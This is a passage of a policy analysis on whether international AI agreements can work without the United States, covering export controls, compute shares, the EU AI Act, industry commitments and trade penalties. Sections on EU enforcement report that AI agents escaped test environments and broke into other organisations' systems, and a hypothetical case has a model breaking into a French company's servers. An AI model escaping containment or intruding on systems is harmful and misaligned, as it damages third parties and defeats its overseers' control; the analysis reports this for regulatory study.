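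Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. In a letter of 26 June, he allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that around 100 American organisations regained access. Anthropic could give Mythos only to organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Fable remained unavailable.

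On 30 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* reports that in return the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards and releases for these and future models. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked the government choosing the customers.

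Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that the administration used export controls to address a domestic cybersecurity problem because they were the strongest tool it had, and that it did not seriously consider the effect on allies. If he is right, the United States was not punishing anyone for supporting international rules. There is also no sign that it has cut off a country for that reason. But a government that depends on American models now knows that it could lose them in an evening, and it may hesitate to enforce a rule that Washington dislikes.

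American membership in an agreement would reduce this risk only if the agreement promised continued access or required Washington to consult the other members first. Without such a promise, the United States can also put pressure on data centres abroad through the chips inside them. Under the November rule, American officials will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. Other states therefore do not fully control even the 28 percent of compute outside the United States.

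### The case that concentration makes absence easier to repair

If the United States and China are both outside an agreement and the United States then joins, coverage rises from 18 to 90 percent. No other state's joining would come close to that effect, and China's would raise coverage only to 28 percent. By contrast, when activity is spread across medium-sized suppliers, dozens of them must join before an agreement covers most of it.

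The United States would then have few companies to supervise. In June one letter to one developer ended access to two leading models the same day, which shows how quickly an international obligation could take effect if the American government chose to enforce it. A regulator could naturally look to the five large owners of compute to check who was running very large training jobs, but it would also need to watch the chips they rent out.

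The number of important companies may shrink further, since Epoch AI thinks the top frontier developers could capture a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. National shares may change less. Europe 2031 assumes that in 2031 China will own about 15 percent of the world's compute, Europe 5 percent and the rest of the world outside the United States 11 percent, which would leave about 69 percent for American owners. If so, an agreement would still need the United States to join in order to cover most of the world's compute.

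Large data centres are also hard to hide. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Outsiders can therefore learn something about a non-participant's capacity without its consent, but much less about who is using it. The Institute for Progress says that the foreign compute available to Chinese companies is hard to measure because data-centre operators rarely identify their customers, and the highest estimate of smuggled chips is more than five times the lowest.

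The number of sites also makes monitoring difficult. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Inspectors could focus on the few large enough for frontier training, but a developer might split a training run among several smaller ones. The American rule of November 2026 counts linked data centres together for a similar reason. Outside observers can probably estimate how much compute a country has, but not confirm that it has stopped training.

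American accession would be hard to obtain, because the Trump administration has said repeatedly that it rejects global governance of AI. An agreement that needs one particular member also gives that member bargaining power, as Russia had over the Kyoto Protocol. If the United States joined in exchange for weaker obligations, the real gain would be smaller than the move from 18 to 90 percent suggests.

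### Open weights and distillation

Both cases assume that a few companies control access to powerful models. Open weights weaken that control because users can keep a published model whatever its developer or government later decides. Distillation weakens it too. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This does not require the strong model's weights, so a limit on transferring weights does not prevent it.

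According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress estimated that American developers' sixteenfold advantage in training compute would put them about 13 months ahead if nobody distilled their models, and that distillation closes roughly half of that gap. That would explain the lead of about six and a half months. The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody has observed a world without distillation and Heffernan's account is second-hand. The Chinese embassy also rejected as entirely unfounded critics' accusations that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, had distilled American models and used restricted American chips in countries such as Thailand.

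This is partly good news for a state that fears a cut-off. Its companies could fall back on a downloaded model that is a few months out of date, which is inconvenient but rarely disastrous. Many users already choose such models. Chinese ones often rank first by the amount of text they process on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many developers. Paying customers still prefer American suppliers by a wide margin. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

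Open weights also reduce what an agreement would gain from American membership. The Indian Express points out that Chinese open-weight models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, and that a system regulating only Western developers would not cover them. If the United States joined an agreement on testing and China did not, the agreement would cover 90 percent of compute but might miss a large share of the models in daily use in those regions. Chinese membership would not solve the whole problem, because American developers could publish weights too.

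Compute still limits what people can do with a copied model. An organisation may be able to run an open-weight model on its own machines, but serving millions of users or running thousands of copies at once takes a large data centre. An agreement on compute could therefore slow large-scale misuse even after the weights became public, though it would do little about a small group that needs only a few copies.

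### How speed and the gap between models change the answer

Winter-Levy and his co-authors advise middle powers to plan around the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. They combine fast or slow progress with a large or small gap to produce four scenarios, named Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy, developers find ways to prevent distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips and increasingly restricts access to the best models.

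The Carnegie article is about national strategy, but the same two variables also help explain how much an agreement loses without a leading supplier.

| Speed of progress | Gap | If the United States is absent | If China is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | The loss is greatest, because the most dangerous systems are American and customers have no good substitute | The loss is smaller, unless a pause gives China time to catch up |
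| Fast | Small | The agreement misses the newest models, though customers can find alternatives | Chinese models soon offer whatever others restrict |
| Slow | Large | The loss is still large, but negotiators have more time to win the United States over | The agreement can still cover the strongest models |
| Slow | Small | Customers can switch, and American pressure has less effect | Limits on transfers achieve little, while shared testing and incident reports remain useful |

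The speed of progress and the size of the gap in what the models can do are connected, as Winter-Levy and his co-authors acknowledge. If open-weight models stay four months behind while the frontier starts to advance three times as fast, the gap will triple. Edwards and Emberson's estimate of the lag therefore cannot show by itself whether the gap is large. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the leader's advantage will keep growing once AI has automated most AI research, because the best system will also produce the fastest improvements. Distillation or theft could slow that growth, but if the prediction is broadly right, fast progress will tend to produce a large gap and make an American absence more harmful.

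Governments' beliefs about military power could widen the gap in access even if the models were similar. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that a state which expects a decisive military advantage from AI will want to keep its best systems away from third parties. A political decision in Washington or Beijing would then leave those third parties in something like Chokepoint World.

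The speed of AI progress also affects how long an agreement remains useful. A UN group on cyber security first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms, according to The Indian Express. An AI agreement that took as long would contain thresholds written for obsolete models. Leicht and Singer (2026) argue more broadly in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI capabilities. When progress is fast, waiting several years for a reluctant supplier to join can do as much damage as going ahead without it.

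Judging by evidence from 2026, the gap between the best American and Chinese models may be small for everyday uses and large for some of the most dangerous ones. On Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March, according to Stanford figures that Heffernan cites. The assessment of Kimi K3 found a larger gap in cyber capabilities, which also led Washington to restrict Mythos and Fable. If so, an agreement on testing widely used models would miss a great deal without China, while an agreement on the strongest cyber capabilities would depend mainly on the United States.

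## Can the other states reach the developers without the leading state's signature?

A state that refuses a treaty is not bound by it, but its companies still want foreign customers, and those customers' governments can set conditions. Developers can also make voluntary commitments, and American states can pass laws on frontier AI while the federal government stays out of every agreement. The European Union has gone furthest, with a law that lets it examine foreign models and fine their developers.

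### How European law applies to a model built abroad

Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a developer's duties depend mainly on where it offers a model rather than where it trained it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains its interpretation of the rules in its *General FAQ*. An American or Chinese company has duties under the Act if it meets three conditions.

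1. It has a general-purpose model. As a rule of thumb, this means a model that took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train and can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Every frontier model passes easily.
2. It is the provider, meaning that it developed the model or had somebody develop it, and offers it under its own name. It does not need an office in Europe. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.
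3. It places the model on the EU market. Online access, a download, a cloud service and an app with the model inside all count. If another firm builds the model into a product for Europe, the original developer remains responsible for the model unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

The provider must then keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before the model goes on the market.

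Models with "systemic risk" carry further duties. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the general threshold, belongs in this group, and the Commission can add smaller models that are just as capable. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than the training compute suggests, but its duties stand unless the Commission agrees. It must:

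- evaluate the model, which includes deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise during development;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model, and the hardware that holds it, against theft and misuse.

These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Open-source developers are exempt from some of the general duties, but only if their models are not in the systemic-risk group.

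All these duties began on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order corrective measures. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which adds that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself.

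Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The Commission has to show intent or negligence and hear the company first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

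### Who signed the Code of Practice, and what the Commission has enforced

Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. According to AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, signatories must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AVERI's work.

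The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list either. Companies that have not signed are still subject to the EU's AI Act and must tell the Commission's AI Office how they intend to comply.

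Most of the leading American developers have therefore accepted a European procedure for checking their models, while their own government rejects global governance of AI. This is probably the best evidence that a large market can influence companies whose home state will not sign an agreement. It is weaker evidence that the companies now act more safely, because several of them already tested their models and published safety policies.

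The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked some of the leading developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither joined informal talks on compliance nor published detailed summaries of their training data, which had been required for a year. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who advises providers, writes that the requests were more complicated than their title, which called them "simple", suggested.

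Over the summer, agents from OpenAI and models from Anthropic had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Both had filed the incident reports that the Act requires, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, which limits what a regulator can learn from their reports.

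By early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it had only requested information and was assessing the replies, and it had fined neither company. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, had predicted that the first three to six months of enforcement would set the tone for years. Four months in, the Commission had made no decisions, which is not unusually slow for a new regulator but is slow compared with the pace of model releases.

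Even so, some campaigners would rather governments use these powers than negotiate new ones. When leaders launched the Call for Control in September, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. According to the Swiss news site cash.ch, he said the EU and the American government could already hold developers to account by enforcing European law and the laws against computer intrusion. He thought the prospect of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end irresponsible conduct.

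Spielkamp is right about the timing. The AI Office used its powers within a month of getting them, while the Council of Europe's AI treaty is still waiting for ratifications. But existing law is quick partly because legislators have already spent years on it. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could fine a model developer. The Act also includes no prison sentences, and its fines can reach a billion euros only for a company with a turnover above about €33 billion. The rest of his plan depends on American prosecutors, who answer to the government that has stayed outside the agreements.

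### Making several markets act together

A company that dislikes one market's conditions can leave that market. To make leaving more expensive, Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that middle powers make access to their combined markets conditional on common safety requirements, including mandatory testing before release and independent audits. Their October 2026 commentary for Project Syndicate, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), names India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members as possible participants. They also want governments to share testing facilities, strengthen their safety research institutes, monitor incidents together and coordinate their agenda for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027.

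The idea's economics depend on testing being mostly a fixed cost. In an invented example, an audit costs a developer €100 million a year no matter how many countries rely on it, and each of five markets brings in €40 million of profit before that cost.

| Markets that require an audit | Audits needed | Profit at stake | Cost | Best choice for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | €40 million | €100 million | Leave that market |
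| Two, same audit | One | €80 million | €100 million | Leave both |
| Three, same audit | One | €120 million | €100 million | Comply |
| Five, same audit | One | €200 million | €100 million | Comply |
| Five, each with its own audit | Five | €200 million | €500 million | Leave all five |

Five countries with incompatible audits do no better than one country alone. The group therefore needs a single standard, and each member must accept an audit that another member has approved. The group could still keep the developer if two of the five members left, but not if three did.

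As in Barrett's game, each member is tempted to drop out. A government that waives the audit gets new models sooner and still benefits from any testing the developer does for the others. Refusing a model also hurts the country that refuses it. The proposal also needs more commitment than some of these governments have shown, since India and Japan did not sign even the Call for Control at its launch.

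Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that it is unrealistic for middle powers to pursue leverage and global governance, and that safety advocates in those countries should work on making the use of AI go well at home. The European record supports a position between his view and that of LaForge and Orr. Developers have accepted a large market's paperwork and outside evaluations, but no government has yet tested whether they would let an auditor block the sale of their strongest model.

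### One version for the world, or several

A market's rules help people outside it only if companies also follow them there. Leicht thinks developing wholly separate AI products for different markets is infeasible. This is persuasive for the underlying model, because a frontier training run costs too much to repeat just for Europe. Once a developer has tested and secured one set of weights, customers everywhere benefit.

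Companies can vary the product around the model much more cheaply than the model itself. In 2023 OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy for about a month after Italy's data protection authority intervened. ChatGPT returned with an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. In the same week, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting that kept their conversations out of training. Italy may have prompted that change, or OpenAI may have planned it anyway.

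A company can also withhold the model. Meta's licence for Llama 4, an open-weight family from 2025, gives people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Customers outside the EU could still use them, so European law changed who had access without necessarily changing the models.

These few cases suggest that rules on testing and security are more likely to spread than rules on labels, age checks or user data. They also suggest that a rule that delays a release may only make one region wait for it.

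### What the developers have promised

Sixteen companies, including American developers and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework defining the risks it would consider intolerable before the Paris summit of February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep those risks below the thresholds it had set.

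Most of the leading American signatories published a framework, some late. But the commitments didn't assign an outside body to check compliance. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without full safety information. Google disagreed, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped that pledge for cases where it had no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

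On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The external auditor is an improvement on what was agreed in Seoul, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. No foreign government signed it, so other states would benefit from any safer conduct but gain no right to see the auditor's findings.

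### Laws inside the United States

Three American states have gone further than the federal government. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

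New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. MINT Research reports that an Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires developers with revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from January 2028. Carly Tryens, writing for AVERI, argues that such rules require security and privacy during audits but give little guidance on how to achieve them.

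| Arrangement | Legally binding | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | The AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate models |
| Seoul commitments | No | No designated outside body |
| White House accord | No | An external auditor and a board committee |
| California law | Yes | The emergency services office receives reports, and the attorney general can seek penalties |
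| New York law | Yes | An office in the state's financial regulator |
| Illinois law | Yes | An independent auditor that the developer commissions |

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on these laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court and calling for federal legislation to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Illinois enacted its statute less than seven months later. But Congress or the courts could still override all three state laws, and other countries would have no say in that decision.

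### A model that stays inside the company for six months

Suppose an American developer finishes training a model on 1 January, uses it internally until 30 June and starts selling it in Europe on 1 July. The model is well above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. However, the Commission treats internal use as placing the model on the market when the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or when it affects the rights of people in the EU.

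| What the model does from January to June | Is it on the EU market during those months? |
|---|---|
| Runs experiments for the developer's next model | Probably not |
| Operates a filter that the developer's European chatbot cannot run without | Yes, because the service depends on it |
| Screens job applications from people in Europe | Yes, because it affects their rights |
| Breaks into a French company's servers during a test | Disputed |

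The boundary may be hard to draw. If the model writes much of the code for a chatbot that Europeans use, lawyers could dispute whether that work is essential to the service. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The break-in is hard to classify under the Act. The developer can cite the research exemption, but the Commission can reply that Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from development as well as sale, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains. Bloomberg's sources said that the summer's incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Lawyers dispute how far the Act applies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), and the planned proceedings could produce the first ruling on the question.

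The Commission should at least know about the model. The developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, so the notice could arrive before training ends in January. But the duty applies to models bound for the EU market, so a company that has not decided whether to sell there might argue that it has nothing to report yet.

On 1 July all the systemic-risk duties clearly apply, and the Commission can evaluate the model and restrict its sale. But a European sales ban in July would not undo a theft of the weights in March, or remove any large lead the model had already given its developer in building the next one.

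California's law covers part of this gap. By default, a large developer must send the state a summary of its internal-use risk assessments every three months, so California should receive about two before the July release. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, and foreign governments have no right to see them. If the developer never sells the model in Europe and uses it only for its own research, the Commission may have no authority over it.

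## Can the other states make staying out too costly?

Conditions on sales put pressure on companies, but a treaty can also put pressure on a government that refused it by restricting that state's trade until it joins. In Barrett's game of ten equal states, an outsider that joins always ends up 2.5 worse off, because it loses 3.5 through its own restraint and gains only 1 in return. If members could impose a loss of more than 2.5 on every outsider, each outsider would do better by joining, and the agreement could grow from four members to ten.

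The penalty therefore has to exceed what the state gains by staying out, and it has to end when the state joins. If the threat of a penalty works, the members never have to impose it. But a government that doubts the threat will wait to see whether they do, and the members must then prefer lost trade and possible retaliation to backing down. Suppose the penalty would cost them $40 billion and they value the absent state's membership at $100 billion. They should impose it only if it raises the chance of that state joining by more than 40 percentage points.

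### Ozone and chemical weapons

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 4 required parties to stop importing these chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and, after an amendment, to stop exporting them to non-parties in 1993. Parties also agreed to refuse non-parties' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They considered refusing goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as some circuit boards, but decided this was impractical. A non-party could keep trading if it showed that it was obeying the limits.

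The parties gave up little by enforcing these rules, since an import ban also protected their own manufacturers from competitors that still used cheap CFCs. South Korea, an industrialising exporter that joined in 1992, is the usual example of a country that the trade rules helped bring in. Every UN member has since joined.

Countries had reasons to join the Montreal Protocol besides its trade rules. In 1990 rich parties agreed to pay developing countries' extra costs through a special fund, and China and India joined within two years. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes for the controlled substances. The United States, a leading producer, took part from the start. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if no other country acted, controls would cost the country about $21 billion and eventually bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion. The trade rules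 in Article 4 were therefore never tested on a leading supplier that expected to lose by joining.

The Chemical Weapons Convention came closer to making staying out too costly. It restricts trade with non-parties in chemicals that have both civilian and weapons uses, and it banned trade with them in one group of these chemicals three years after it took effect in April 1997. The United States had signed but not ratified the convention, so its chemical companies risked losing trade with member states.

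The Congressional Record (1997) shows how supporters used this argument in the Senate debate. The heads of 53 chemical companies had warned in 1996 that the industry's position as the world's preferred supplier was at risk. A speaker told the Senate that rejecting the treaty would cost the industry a significant part of its $60 billion export business, and said many in the industry agreed on a figure of $600 million a year. That is only 1 percent of $60 billion, and it came from an industry that wanted ratification. The speaker also did not explain how it was calculated. But even the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which argued against ratification, conceded that American chemical exporters would face stricter limits if the United States stayed out.

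The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed, five days before the treaty took effect, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*. With so small a margin, the industry's support may have been decisive. But senators had other reasons to vote for it. The Los Angeles Times' *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism* argued that only the treaty gave the United States a way to get Russia's stocks destroyed and to start inspections where it had suspicions. The chemical industry had also been closely involved in the negotiations, so the treaty already suited it fairly well. And the United States was giving up very little, because it had already committed to destroying its own chemical weapons.

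The same trade limits did much less to bring in states that wanted the weapons. Issues in Science and Technology listed North Korea, Syria, Egypt, Iraq and Libya as the likely possessors still outside the treaty shortly before the penalties began. Libya joined in 2004 as part of a wider settlement with the United States and Britain, Iraq in 2009 under a new government, and Syria in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. North Korea and Egypt are still outside.

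### What a small tariff does in Nordhaus's model

Both treaties restricted trade in the goods they regulated. The economist William Nordhaus (2015) proposed a broader penalty in *Climate Clubs*. Members of his club would each adopt policies that put at least an agreed price on carbon dioxide emissions, and they would charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff does not need to reflect the emissions from making each product, because it is meant to make countries join.

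Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 combinations of four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, and 11 tariff rates, from 0 to 10 percent. For each combination, he used a model to look for a set of members that no region or group of regions would want to change.

Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $12.50 or $25 a ton, most or all regions joined even when the tariff was very low, and a 3 percent tariff was enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation. At $50, it took a tariff of about 5 percent to capture nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even at 10 percent, because cutting emissions that deeply would have cost them more than the tariff did. Across the 40 combinations that included a tariff, the United States joined in 70 percent, China in 63 percent and India in 53 percent.

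In one example, the other rich countries have joined at $25 a ton and the United States is deciding what to do.

| Tariff on non-members | US net benefit if it joins | US net benefit if it stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$1.2 billion a year | $7.0 billion a year | −$8.2 billion a year |
| 4% | $35.5 billion a year | −$8.6 billion a year | $44.1 billion a year |

The tariff raises the United States' gain from joining, compared with staying out, by $52.3 billion a year. Most of that, $36.7 billion, is what it would gain as a member by taxing imports from countries still outside. The other $15.6 billion is what members' tariffs would cost it if it stayed out, which alone exceeds the $8.2 billion it saves by not joining.

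This reward exists because a small tariff can benefit the country that charges it. Foreign sellers cut their prices to keep their customers, so they bear part of the tax. In the model, an extra 1 percent American tariff on Chinese goods raises American income by 0.1 percent. Nordhaus points out that most sanctions instead hurt the countries that impose them as well as their targets. An embargo on chips or chipmaking machines would too, because the seller loses the sale.

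The model also assumes that non-members do not retaliate. Nordhaus wanted to change international trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but a government that refuses to join the club could refuse that change too. In Iverson's (2024) two-tier version, countries outside the first tier must price carbon at a fixed fraction of the first tier's average or face tariffs. The stable first tier consists of the United States and the EU, and the world achieves about a third of the efficient emissions cut, more than four times what countries would achieve without coordination. But this design still has the United States penalizing others.

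### Certified and uncertified countries

The best-known proposal of this kind for AI, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), is for an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or individual models. To be certified, a country would have to adopt and enforce AI rules that met an international standard. The proposal borrows from the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering controls, which assess whether governments supervise their industries properly.

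*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, summarises a proposal to use trade restrictions to give countries a reason to seek certification. Certified countries would have to ban imports of goods that integrate AI from uncertified countries. A second condition could ban exports of AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to those countries. The two bans would make certification valuable, and its value would grow with each new member. Trager, Kreps and Harack think a few major players could start the scheme before most countries agreed. The scheme excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes.

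If the United States were the uncertified country, the import ban would be very hard to apply. The report's ban covers goods "whose supply chains embody AI", which by now could include almost any product whose makers used an American model to write software, design parts or plan deliveries. Interpreted strictly, the ban would stop most American exports and leave importers short of medicines, aircraft and software. Members would need a narrower list, perhaps only AI models and products that cannot work without them.

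Certifying countries also means an American developer could meet every safety standard and still lose its customers because its government had not joined. The developer would then have a reason to lobby for membership, much as the chemical companies did. But it would have less reason to meet the standard in the meantime, so the scheme would probably need an exception for companies that accept inspection. The Montreal Protocol made a similar exception for countries that complied without joining.

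The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, has drafted a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which European law presumes systemic risk. Only parties could own AI chips or chipmaking equipment that might lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. For other states, the draft provides a series of increasingly severe measures:

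- Parties would normally refuse to sell a non-party AI chips or the machines to make them. Even ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, which many everyday products contain, would need authorisation.
- A non-party could still rent chips in a member's data centre, where inspectors would monitor their use. The commentary suggests that members could end this too, along with access to AI models.
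- If there were credible evidence that a state was working towards superintelligence, members could use trade and financial restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- If those measures failed, or in an emergency, a member could sabotage the project, seize chips or attack the facilities. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

Leaving would also be hard. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that a state would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

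The draft relies on the United States and China both joining. They would be the first two members of the council that runs the agreement, and both would have to approve its major decisions. According to the draft, no agreement would be viable without the two countries, and together they are expected to attract nearly all the others. They may well be able to bring in a holdout with a few data centres. But nobody could credibly threaten the United States or China with air strikes for refusing to join, so if either stayed out, the others would have to rely on trade pressure.

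### The suppliers behind the chips

An embargo on the United States would need the cooperation of the countries that supply its chip industry. The MIRI draft's commentary lists the parts of the supply chain with the fewest suppliers as of 2025. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and Taiwan's TSMC had about 90 percent of the market for fabricating the most advanced logic chips. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. South Korea's SK Hynix sold more than half of it in 2025, while Samsung, also South Korean, and the American company Micron had roughly a fifth each. These shares can shift quickly as new generations of chips come out. Japan's main strength is in less well-known products. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat and develop silicon wafers for EUV production, and Japanese companies supply most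 of the light-sensitive chemicals applied to them.

| Input | Country that could withhold it | Effect on the United States | American alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands | New factories stall, and existing machines gradually suffer without parts and service | None |
| Advanced chip fabrication | Taiwan | Supply of new AI chips falls sharply within months | Intel's factories, and TSMC and Samsung plants on American soil |
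| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Roughly four-fifths of the supply disappears | Micron, which makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan |
| Wafer-coating machines and chemicals | Japan | Chemical stocks run out, and new production lines stall | Few for EUV production |

An AI chip needs every one of these inputs, so a single supplier could do much of the damage alone by withholding its own. But each government would then prefer that another take the risk, because the country that acted would suffer most of the American retaliation while all the members would benefit.

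An embargo would also leave existing chips running, and the United States has most of the world's AI compute. That stock has been growing very rapidly and American developers would lose that growth, but they could probably keep training frontier models for at least a year by moving chips from other uses. During that year, their government could look for other suppliers and put pressure on the countries imposing the embargo.

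Japan did something similar on a small scale in 2019, when it tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. South Korean companies found other sources, expanded production at home and kept their factories running. Japan eased the controls in 2023. EUV machines would be much harder to replace than chemicals, but a single threat to withhold them would give the United States a strong reason to start developing alternatives.

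### What Washington could do in return

The supplier countries rely on the United States for parts of the same supply chain. The light source in an EUV machine comes from ASML's subsidiary in San Diego. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix use machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and chip designers around the world depend heavily on American software. The United States also claims legal control over some foreign products made with American technology, and it used this rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC. If the Netherlands stopped shipping machines to Arizona, the United States could stop components from reaching the Netherlands. Soon no country would get new machines, including those that had joined the treaty.

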